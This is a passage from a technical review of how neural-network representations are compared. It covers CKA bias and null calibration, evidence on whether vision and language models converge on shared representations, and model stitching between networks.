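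### High scores for unrelated activations

Whether a score of 0.8 indicates strong resemblance depends on what unrelated representations would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for CKA, this baseline depends on the model's width, which is the number of columns in the representation matrix.

Fill two representations with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, with $d$ columns each. The dot product of an input with itself is then about $d$. The dot product of two different inputs is zero on average, with a typical size of $\sqrt d$. In the numerator of CKA, the $n$ entries on the diagonal contribute about $nd^2$, and the rest cancel out. The denominator also has to count the entries off the diagonal, which add about $n^2d$. So

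$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2 d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 4,096 columns and 1,000 inputs, the baseline score for two unrelated representations is 0.80. Both tables of dot products include each input's similarity to itself, and with enough columns this trivial agreement makes up most of the score. Reducing the baseline to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

Real activations usually have a lower baseline, because they vary much more along some directions than others. If the variances along the principal directions are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the same calculation works with $d$ replaced by an effective number of dimensions, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. A layer with 4,096 columns but only 100 effective dimensions would have a baseline of 0.09 with 1,000 inputs. The effective number of dimensions can differ a lot between two models, so each comparison needs its own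 estimate of the baseline.

Gröger and colleagues prove that the bias persists when two representations share a genuine signal, so their CKA on a fixed number of inputs still rises towards 1 as the representations get wider. With random data as above, a pair whose true CKA is 0.25 would score about 0.85 at 4,096 columns and 1,000 inputs, barely more than the 0.80 for an unrelated pair. This makes some older results hard to interpret. For example, Kornblith and colleagues reported that image networks become more similar as their layers get wider, with CKA approaching 1. Wider networks may really learn more similar representations, but ordinary CKA would tend to rise with width even if they didn't.

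Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its expected value for unrelated models doesn't depend on width. With 1,000 inputs, each of an input's 10 nearest neighbours in one model has a 10/999 chance of being among its 10 nearest neighbours in an unrelated model, so the expected overlap is about 0.01. RSA also stays near zero for unrelated data in simulations by Gröger and colleagues. Procrustes scores rise with width much as CKA scores do. Average CCA peaks when there are about as many columns as inputs, and PWCCA climbs towards its maximum beyond that point.

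Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. Two 2-layer models allow 4 comparisons, while two 32-layer models allow 1,024. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 4 would be about 1 standard deviation above the average, and the best of 1,024 would be more than 3 above it. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score. The search can also favour layers with many effective dimensions, since these have the highest baseline.

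### Calibrating a score against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues deal with both problems by finding out what each comparison would score by chance. Their procedure, null calibration, works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the observed score $s$.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input in one model lines up with a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times. They use between 200 and 500 shuffles.
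3. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones and pick a threshold $\tau$ near the top. With 200 shuffles and a 5% error rate, $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the inputs, leaving each model's width and the distances within it unchanged. In the random-data example, the shuffled scores would cluster tightly around 0.80, so an observed 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the true value. An unrelated pair scores above zero at most 5% of the time.

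When researchers report the best score among many layer pairs, they also have to calibrate the search. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. They repeat this with new shuffles to see how high the best score gets by chance, and set the threshold from those results. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best does not work. In simulations with unrelated data, Gröger and colleagues found that scores calibrated this way still rose with the number of layers.

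The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. A test set with ten questions about each of a hundred documents violates this assumption, because questions about the same document resemble each other in both models. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles so that they preserve these groups. Passing the test also shows fairly little, since two models that both separated English from French inputs, and agreed on nothing else, could score above chance on a mixed test set. The size of the calibrated score is more informative than its statistical significance.

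For CKA there is also an analytical correction. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero, which removes each input's similarity to itself, and replaces every sum of products in the CKA formula with

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij} + \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}\,\sum_{ij} L_{ij}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_{ijm} K_{ij}L_{jm}\right)$$

The last two terms do the centring, so $K$ and $L$ here come from the original activations. Unlike ordinary CKA, the result can be slightly negative. Gröger and colleagues found that it closely matches calibrated CKA for a single pair of layers. It takes less computation, but it does not correct for searching over layers.

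### Whether the scores track anything important

Calibration shows whether a similarity score is higher than chance, but not whether the differences that change the score affect what the model can do. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a good measure should respond only to changes that affect what a representation is useful for. The paper tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA mainly on copies of BERT, an early language model, trained from different random starting weights.

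A similarity measure should score copies of BERT that differ only in their random initialization as similar. PWCCA failed this test because it placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did best, and Procrustes distance could at least distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

Ding and colleagues next damaged a representation on purpose. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained probes to read the sentiment of a sentence from what remained. A measure counted as detecting the damage once its score showed a larger difference between the damaged layer and the original than between two copies of BERT with different random starts. CKA did not detect the damage until 97% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing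 gives 50%). Procrustes distance detected it at about 85% (accuracy 70%) and PWCCA at about 55% (accuracy 75%). CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions, which makes it less sensitive to random differences between copies but also to the loss of information that a probe can use.

They then checked more systematically whether models that are further apart on a measure also differ more in accuracy. The numbers are rank correlations, so 1 would mean perfect agreement:

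| What varied between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed of fine-tuning | sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds of initial training and fine-tuning | antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
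| Random seeds of initial training and fine-tuning | number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The last two rows come closest to comparing separately developed language models, because the models differed in their initial training as well as their fine-tuning. The scores are also least informative in these rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models' accuracies may have varied too little on these tests for any measure to detect the differences. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a similarity score as a substitute for measuring what models can do.

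CKA is also easy to manipulate. Klabunde and colleagues report that Davari and colleagues (2022) changed CKA scores without changing the networks' function. Even a single outlier can lower CKA substantially, as the four inputs used earlier show. If both models represent the inputs as $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and sort them by whether their value is positive, CKA is 1. If the first value in one model then changes from 1 to 10, that model still sorts all four inputs as before, but CKA after centring drops to 0.51.

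### Same function, different representation

These examples suggest that similar representations and similar behaviour may have no necessary connection. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove in *Not all solutions are created equal* that there is none in two-layer linear networks, where they could describe every combination of weights that solves a task.

One of Braun and colleagues' tasks links items to positions in a tree of categories. Many settings of the weights solve it perfectly, and most of them allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. They picked one in which the items form the outline of an elephant. The network still gave the right answers, but the similarities between its hidden activations were unrelated to the tree. It is even simpler to make a network with the same representation and a different function, by changing only the second layer's weights.

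They then let pairs of networks drift through the space of perfect solutions and compared them along the way. With the flexible solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Predicting one network's activations from the other's by linear regression was little better at showing whether the functions matched, because the result depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used.

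RSA became reliable only for solutions with the smallest possible weights or activations. The training data determines the similarities between inputs in these solutions, so two networks with the same kind of minimal solution to the same task must have the same similarities. But a network that minimises its weights and one that minimises its activations may still score below 1, even though they compute the same function.

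Trained networks often end up with representations that reflect their task. According to Braun and colleagues, robustness to noise in the weights explains this. Random disturbances of the weights do more damage when activations and outgoing weights are large, so only minimal solutions perform best under this noise. Better performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not explain it, since flexible solutions can do equally well on both. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that keep weights small could have the same effect as noise in the weights.

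The proofs cover only small linear networks, but experiments with a nonlinear network support the same conclusion. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the training images did not change. Ordinary training would not produce such a network, so the result is little evidence of how often representation and function diverge in real models. But it shows that a shared function can't be inferred from a similarity score alone.

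Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

### Choosing a measure

Neighbour overlap is the natural choice for measuring whether two models put the same inputs next to each other. Its chance level is known and low. Scores from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable, because the 10 nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. Neighbour overlap also doesn't measure whether two models that agree on small clusters arrange those clusters alike.

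Debiased or calibrated CKA is suitable for comparing overall layout, as is calibrated Procrustes distance if low-variance directions might matter. They might for an internal skill, because the information the skill needs may account for little of the variance in a model's representations. RSA is an option when only the order of the distances matters. The choice between measuring local and overall layout can change the conclusion. After calibration, the trend that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of convergence between models largely disappeared for CKA but remained for neighbour overlap, which measures local layout.

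Linear regression can show whether one model's activations contain the information in another's. It is often useful that regression has a direction, because a large model may contain everything a small one does without the reverse being true. CCA treats the two models symmetrically. Both methods need many more inputs than activation dimensions, and regression also needs to be checked on held-out inputs.

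None of these measures shows whether a model's later layers could work with another model's activations, which is what the third premise requires. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with a test that feeds one image model's activations into another. The paper reports that CKA values have no intuitive meaning by comparison, and that a refined version of CKA can differ significantly from that test's result.

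## Whether language models converge on shared representations

The second premise is that different language models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. The best-known claim of this kind, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), is much stronger. It holds that neural networks converge towards one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in training data, objective and type of input. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach and a caption describing it represent the same scene, so a good enough vision model and a good enough language model should both recover how that scene relates to others. In the idealised version of the argument, the distances between all inputs are the same in both models.

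### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues, whose method Gröger and colleagues describe, gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For every pair of layers, they computed the overlap between each image's 10 nearest neighbours and its caption's 10 nearest neighbours, and they kept the highest score. More capable language models overlapped more with the vision models.

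The premise concerns two language models, but this experiment always compares a language model with a vision model. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a median overlap of 0.091 on 256 captioned images, where chance would give 0.04. A typical language model therefore shares about one neighbour in ten with a vision model. Because this overlap is so small, two such language models might share all ten neighbours with each other, or none. The results for images and captions make agreement between language models more plausible, but researchers have to measure it separately.

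### Images and captions after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They calibrated every score against shuffled captions, including the search for the best pair of layers. For each measure, they then correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
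|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Size could have inflated raw CKA substantially here. The ratio of columns to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, and for random activations that alone would raise the chance level from 0.16 to 0.89.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports a narrower claim, that networks converge towards shared local neighbourhoods. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse. The models agree on which inputs are neighbours but do not seem to agree on how close those neighbours are. A version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration.

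*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and counts only which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that counts only which inputs are related. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, directly or through one another. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

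After calibration, all 204 pairs scored above chance on this measure, and scores generally rose with model capability. You et al. conclude that models also converge globally when compared by relations rather than distances.

They then brought distances back in gradually. Each link or neighbour that two models share counts for

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical distance in that model. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% mismatch in length reduces the weight to 0.39. The scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees, and at $\tau = 0.01$ they fell to about 6% for both. Some fall is inevitable, because the formula can only lower a score. It is more informative that the rise with capability also flattened as the requirement became stricter.

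The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree, the shortest tree connecting all inputs, always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If the tree lacked one of these links, adding it would create a loop containing a longer link from the same input, and removing that longer link would leave a shorter tree that still connected everything. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. This explains why You and colleagues' two relational measures correlate at 0.968 across model pairs. The other shared links, which carry global information, were more common than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

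### The disputed global trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration showed that the CKA trend is spurious. They argue that in a search over layers for the highest CKA score, the layers with the highest chance level tend to determine the calibration threshold, but the best real score may come from different layers.

Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. A small model has a best CKA of 0.50 with a vision model, and a larger one has 0.55. In both, the best-matching layer has a chance level of 0.10. Calibrated at that layer, the scores would be 0.44 and 0.50, and the larger model would still be ahead. But suppose that the highest chance level anywhere in the network is 0.20 for the small model and 0.35 for the larger one. Calibrating the maximum then gives

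$$\frac{0.50 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.38 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.55 - 0.35}{1 - 0.35} = 0.31$$

and the order reverses, although nothing about the matching layers has changed.

In four families of language models, the threshold did follow the highest chance level in this way. Shi and colleagues correlated the best CKA score with language-model size in each family and averaged over the vision models:

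| Family | Parameters (billions) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend would not survive there either. When they chose in advance to use a layer at the middle or end of each network, calibration no longer changed the direction of the trend in any family. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so even a perfect ordering by size would be weak evidence.

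The calibration is still valid, since a score above the threshold is unlikely to be due to chance. But calibrated scores are hard to compare across models, because the size of the correction depends on layers that may have nothing to do with the match.

Clipping extreme activation values also affects the results. Huh and colleagues clipped them before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, but without it they were −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend is therefore sensitive to clipping too, although it survives calibration much better than the CKA trend. Whether vision and language models converge globally remains open.

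### Agreement between language models

*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare representations across language models. It compared the final-layer activations of the last token in 11 base models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama, Falcon and GPT-J. The inputs were commonsense questions from the benchmark Winogrande and programming problems from HumanEval.

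Some models differed substantially from the rest, but which ones depended on the measure and the task. Falcon stood out on Winogrande under Procrustes distance and a neighbour-based measure, but much less under two others. Under Procrustes distance, GPT-J looked ordinary on Winogrande but unusual on HumanEval. On Winogrande, similarity scores from different measures had an average correlation of only 0.35 across the same pairs of models. Klabunde and colleagues concluded that representations "do not seem to be universal".

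The final layer may be a poor place to look for shared representations, because it feeds directly into the choice of the next token and the models divide text into tokens differently. The scores were also uncalibrated, and some measures had no clear upper limit, so Klabunde and colleagues could not always tell whether uniform scores meant that the models were all similar or all dissimilar.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models. Eight are encoders such as BERT, which mostly learn by filling in gaps in a text. The other eight predict the next token and range from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. To represent each sentence, they averaged its tokens' activations in the second-to-last layer.

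Across 10,000 sentences from the web, RSA between pairs of models averaged about 0.53, which is far above chance but well short of a shared representation. At that level, one model's ranking of distances accounts for roughly 28% of the variance in another's.

Wu and Khosla then repeated the correlation using only pairs of nearby sentences, keeping a pair if either sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in either model. The correlation was about 0.10 when neighbours were the nearest 0.5% of sentences and about 0.31 when they were the nearest 20%. They conclude that models' representations share a broad layout but are much less similar within neighbourhoods.

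The 0.10 understates local agreement, because unrelated models would score below 0 on this version. About half of the pairs kept would be close in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the other half the reverse. If ranks run from 0 to 1 and the neighbours' distances are near the bottom of the overall ranking, the covariance is −1/16 and the variance 5/48, which gives a correlation of −0.6. The contrast with 0.53 therefore exaggerates the difference between near and far.

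A second version of the score avoids this problem by weighting each pair by its closeness in both models, so that unrelated models score about 0. Wu and Khosla again found lower agreement among close sentences with this version. Part of that drop is still expected, because any correlation shrinks when the distances vary little. Agreement within neighbourhoods is probably weaker, but these scores do not establish by how much.

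Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap on increasingly large sets of captions, which tests finer distinctions. Each doubling of the set cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, but hardly changed the overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starts. Because these copies had the same architecture and training recipe, the result shows that the random start matters little, but it doesn't show how similar models from different developers are.

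### What the agreement depends on

High agreement on web text could simply mean that all models separate sport from cookery. Wu and Khosla tested this with groups of 50 sentences that have something in common. The comparison figure is 0.48, the average RSA over a varied set of sentences of the same kind:

| What the sentences in a group share | Average RSA |
|---|---|
| Underlying task or correct answer | 0.52 |
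| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Context | 0.46 |
| Relations between different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |

Models agree about as much on most groups of sentences as on the varied set, so topic alone does not explain the resemblance. They agree less on sentences with the same grammatical form but different content, so part of the ordinary agreement may come from models separating sentence structures in similar ways.

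In another test, Wu and Khosla compared one model's layout of the original sentences with the other model's layout of altered versions. Paraphrasing lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Changes such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. But turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president" made almost no difference.

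The models may still represent who advised whom. Both sentences are about presidents, doctors and advice, so swapping the roles may shift a sentence's representation very little compared with its distance from sentences about bicycles. An RSA score of 0.5 therefore gives almost no information about whether two models represent roles alike, though performance on a reasoning task can depend on how a model represents them.

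Some agreement has nothing to do with meaning. When both models received lists of invented words, RSA was still 0.31.

### Level and trend

Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement within pairs of models and found it stronger globally than locally. Gröger and colleagues measured whether agreement rises with capability, and found convergence locally but little evidence of it globally. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

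Wu and Khosla point out that stronger global agreement does not imply that global agreement grows more with capability. Suppose that, on a common scale, local agreement rises from 0.05 for weak models to 0.15 for strong ones, while global agreement stays at 0.5. Global agreement is higher throughout, but only local agreement rises with capability.

The inputs also differ, since Gröger and colleagues compared images with captions, while Wu and Khosla gave all their models the same text. Wu and Khosla's main results are averages over all pairs of models, including both encoders and models that predict the next token, so they do not show whether more capable language models have more similar representations.

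### Which language models resemble each other

In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) compared 43 language models from 10 families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. They first examined what the distances between different sentences' activations depend on in each layer. They described about 7,700 artificial sentences with relative clauses by 12 features, including syntax and how common the words are. They then fitted a weighted combination of feature differences to the distances between activations, and measured each feature's importance by how much the fit worsened when they shuffled that feature.

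A model's linguistic signature consists of the 12 importances for each layer, in layer order. Two models have similar signatures if the same features matter at corresponding depths. Jalouzot and colleagues stretched or compressed the layer sequences to compare models with different numbers of layers, then looked for properties that predict how far apart two signatures are.

Release date was the best predictor, followed by model family. Parameter count, amount of training text and number of layers mattered less. Whether a model was a transformer mattered little.

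This result fits poorly with the simple explanation that size drives convergence, but it doesn't settle the role of capability. Newer models are usually more capable than older ones of the same size, so release date may partly stand in for capability. The result also doesn't show convergence. Release date would predict similarity if models from the same year resembled each other and representations changed over the years, even if newer models were no closer to one another than older ones were. The signatures are also a partial description, since even in the middle layers, where the fit was best, the fitted distances correlated with the real ones at 0.5 to 0.7.

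### Why models might converge

The simplest explanation is that models learn from similar data to do similar tasks. Most language models learn to predict text, and much of that text comes from the web. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers attributed convergence to the distribution of training data, to scale and to training objectives. The importance of model family fits this explanation, since models in a family usually share data and training recipes. But family and release date each reflect many design choices besides data, so Jalouzot and colleagues' comparison cannot isolate the effect of data.

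Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, offer a more specific account. They built artificial languages in which each sentence starts from one hidden symbol. The symbol expands into two others, each of which expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but differ in the rules for the lower ones, much as a sentence and its translation share content but not words.

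The best way to predict the next token in such a language is to work upwards from the tokens so far, inferring hidden symbols, and then work downwards to the next token. If the layers carry out these steps in order, the middle layers contain the most abstract symbols, which the languages share. As predicted, in small transformers trained on these languages, the representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar in the middle layers than near the input and output. The same pattern appeared when Doshi and colleagues trained two separate transformers, one on each language.

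The theory also explains why similarity might grow with capability. Networks learn these rules from the bottom up. With little data, a network learns only the rules specific to its own language and has nothing abstract in common with another network. With more data, it also learns the shared rules, and the similarity appears even though training doesn't directly reward it.

In Doshi and colleagues' theory, middle layers also retain surface details that later layers will need, and these details obscure the shared content. The theory therefore predicts that translations will look more alike after subtracting whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this for English, Polish and Romanian sentences in Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. However, that test compares languages within a single model, and the evidence from separate models comes only from artificial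 languages designed to share their upper levels.

The theory also does not explain why two models trained on English disagree as much as they do. The hierarchy is the same for both at every level, so two ideal learners should end up with the same layout. Real models may have learned different parts of the hierarchy, or some of the layout may depend on chance during training.

Shi and colleagues studied how the training process affects linear autoencoders, networks that learn to encode their input and then reconstruct it. They trained many copies from different random starts and checked whether pairs reached a CKA of at least 0.99. Under plain gradient descent, none of 500 pairs did, even with unlimited data. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, pairs reliably reached this threshold from about 4,000 examples. This matches Braun and colleagues' finding that only the smallest solutions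 to a task have a fixed representation.

Neighbourhoods seem less fragile. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images without weight decay, and all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours within the tolerance set in advance, although the researchers had expected otherwise based on the theory.

Training objectives could also matter. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, two learners with different objectives can agree on the order of all distances while disagreeing on the distances themselves. This result does not explain why real vision and language models match on neighbours but not on distances. If it did, some increasing function would convert one model's distances into the other's, but the best such function explained almost none of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit.

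### How much of the premise survives

RSA, which does not have CKA's bias towards wide models, shows moderate agreement, better than chance, between language models from different developers. For models of up to about 7 billion parameters, this evidence supports the premise well if it requires only a partly shared layout. It does not show that language models have nearly the same representation or approach one as they improve.

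A partly shared layout may not be enough to match capability factors to model internals. Benchmark questions cover a narrow range of text. A thousand grade-school maths problems probably lie closer together than a thousand random web pages, so agreement on them depends on fine distinctions, where models seem to agree less. The high agreement among sentences that share a task is encouraging, but those sentences are rephrasings of one task, while a maths benchmark requires a model to distinguish similar-looking problems with different solutions.

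## Model stitching and the transfer of directions between models

The third premise is that a model's later layers can use what its representations have in common with another model's. Researchers test this with model stitching, in which they feed activations from one network's early layers through a small trained map into another network's later layers and measure how well the combined network performs.

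### The stitched model

Let $f_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ layers of a network $f$, and let $g_{>j}$ be the layers of a network $g$ that come after layer $j$. With a map $T$ between them, the stitched model is

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

Researchers freeze both networks and train only $T$. The score is usually the stitching penalty, which is the test loss of $h$ minus that of $g$. If $g$ misclassifies 5% of test images and $h$ misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

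Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the idea in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to test whether two image networks capture the same information. They point out that a suitable map exists whenever $f$'s activations determine the input, since one could reconstruct the image and run $g$'s own early layers on it. A stitch is therefore informative only if $T$ is simple.

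Most researchers make $T$ affine, so it multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In a transformer, the same $T$ applies at every token position and can't move information between tokens.

The restrictions on $T$ play the same role as the invariances of a similarity measure. The two models from earlier, whose columns were $(10a,\, b)$ and $(a,\, 10b)$, had a CKA of 0.02. An affine map can divide the first column by 10 and multiply the second by 10, which gives a penalty of zero. If $T$ may only rotate the activations, it can't rescale the columns this way.

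Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed stitching into a general tool for comparing networks. They describe an affine $T$ as a compromise between using no map and retraining all of $g$'s later layers. Without a map, stitching fails even for two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Retraining all the later layers can produce good performance even when $f$ is untrained. As a check, they stitched untrained early layers into a trained network through a simple map. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map alone could not compensate for the lack of training.

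When two networks differed only in their random initialization, replacing the early layers of one, up to any depth, with those of the other raised error by at most about 3 percentage points. When one network was trained on labelled images and the other without labels, the maximum was about 5 points. CKA scores for the same networks were inconsistent. They were sometimes 0 in the first comparison and ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 in the second.

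Part of the reason is that $T$ can discard whatever $g$ doesn't use. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but $T$ can give those columns zero weight. The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers, whereas CKA is symmetric and can show only that two networks differ. Bansal and colleagues found that a weaker network improved when its early layers were replaced with those of a network that had seen more data, trained for longer or had wider layers.

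### Two ways to train the map

Bansal and colleagues trained $T$ on the task itself, as Lenc and Vedaldi had proposed, so that $h$ gives as many right answers as possible. This is task-loss matching. In direct matching, $T$ has to reproduce the activations that $g$ would have computed itself:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2$$

Direct matching uses no labels, and for an affine $T$ it is an ordinary regression problem.

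Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that task-loss matching can be badly misleading. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers to sort images into ten classes. They stitched every layer to every other, both within a network and between networks, and checked how often the best-scoring layer was the right one. They counted a layer as right if it was the same layer, when stitching within a network, or the layer at the same depth, when stitching between two.

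| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task-loss matching, a transformer layer usually appeared more similar to some other layer than to itself.

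Balogh and Jelasity's proposed explanation is that $T$ produces activations that $g$ never computes on real images. A late layer of $f$ may already have sorted the images into ten clusters. $T$ can then get good accuracy by mapping each cluster to any point for which $g$'s remaining layers output the right label, even if that point is far from anything $g$ normally computes at that layer.

To test this, they trained a detector for each layer to tell the network's usual activations apart from unusual ones. Under task-loss matching, the detectors could often separate the stitched activations from $g$'s own almost perfectly. This happened even in some cases where they stitched a layer to itself and started $T$ as the identity map, which was already a perfect solution.

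Balogh and Jelasity recommend training the map by direct matching and then measuring the stitched model's accuracy as before. Stitched models that scored well under direct matching had activations within $g$'s usual range. Ding and colleagues designed tests that check a measure against the accuracy of probes. On these tests, direct matching had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 in every setting, while CKA's fell as low as 0.63.

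Direct matching of a layer to itself has an exact solution, so the perfect scores within a network deserve less weight. Between two transformers, direct matching barely beat chance at identifying the corresponding layer. Identifying the exact layer may be too strict a test for transformers, because each layer only adds to a running sum and neighbouring layers resemble each other. But language models are also transformers, so a good stitch between two of them is weak evidence that the stitched layers have corresponding roles.

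Direct matching can also be too strict. Suppose $g$ has one column with a variance of 100 and another with a variance of 1, and its later layers use only the second. A map that gets the first column right and misses the second accounts for 99% of the variance, but the stitched model still fails. A bad result under direct matching may therefore mean only that $T$ was fitted to the wrong columns. Failure under task-loss matching is stronger evidence of incompatibility, because training could choose any $T$ that lowered the task loss and still produced none that worked. Balogh and Jelasity accept such a failure as evidence that two networks are incompatible.

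### Models that rely on different cues

Direct matching can also make two networks look similar when they rely on different features, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* shows with image classifiers. One network was trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs with an added pixel pattern whose colour revealed the class. The second network relied on the pattern so heavily that it did only slightly better than chance without it. When stitched at a late layer, the two networks still appeared highly similar under every training objective, including direct matching.

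Late layers of both networks mostly encode which of the ten classes an image belongs to, so a simple map can translate one network's clusters into the other's. The usual procedure does not show that one network recognises cats and the other recognises a colour.

The paper's remedy is to train $T$ on inputs that $f$ cannot tell apart from real ones:

1. Start from random noise and adjust it until $f$'s activation at the stitching layer is nearly the same as for a real image. Do this for every training image.
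2. Train $T$ on these artificial inputs, so that the stitched model responds to each one as $g$ does. The target can be $g$'s activations or its outputs.
3. Test the stitched model on real images.

If the two networks are insensitive to the same details, $g$ responds to each artificial input much as it does to the real image, so the change of training data makes little difference. But if $f$ depends only on the pixel pattern, its artificial inputs can be noise with the right colours. $T$ then learns to reproduce $g$'s responses to noise and fails on real photographs. In the experiment, agreement between the stitched model and $g$ dropped to chance by the later layers.

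With ordinary stitching, $T$ also sometimes relied on a cue that neither network had learned to use, because the cue predicted the right answer in $T$'s training data. The artificial inputs largely prevented this for most ways of training $T$. They cannot help when $T$ learns from the true labels, because those labels don't depend on how $g$ responds.

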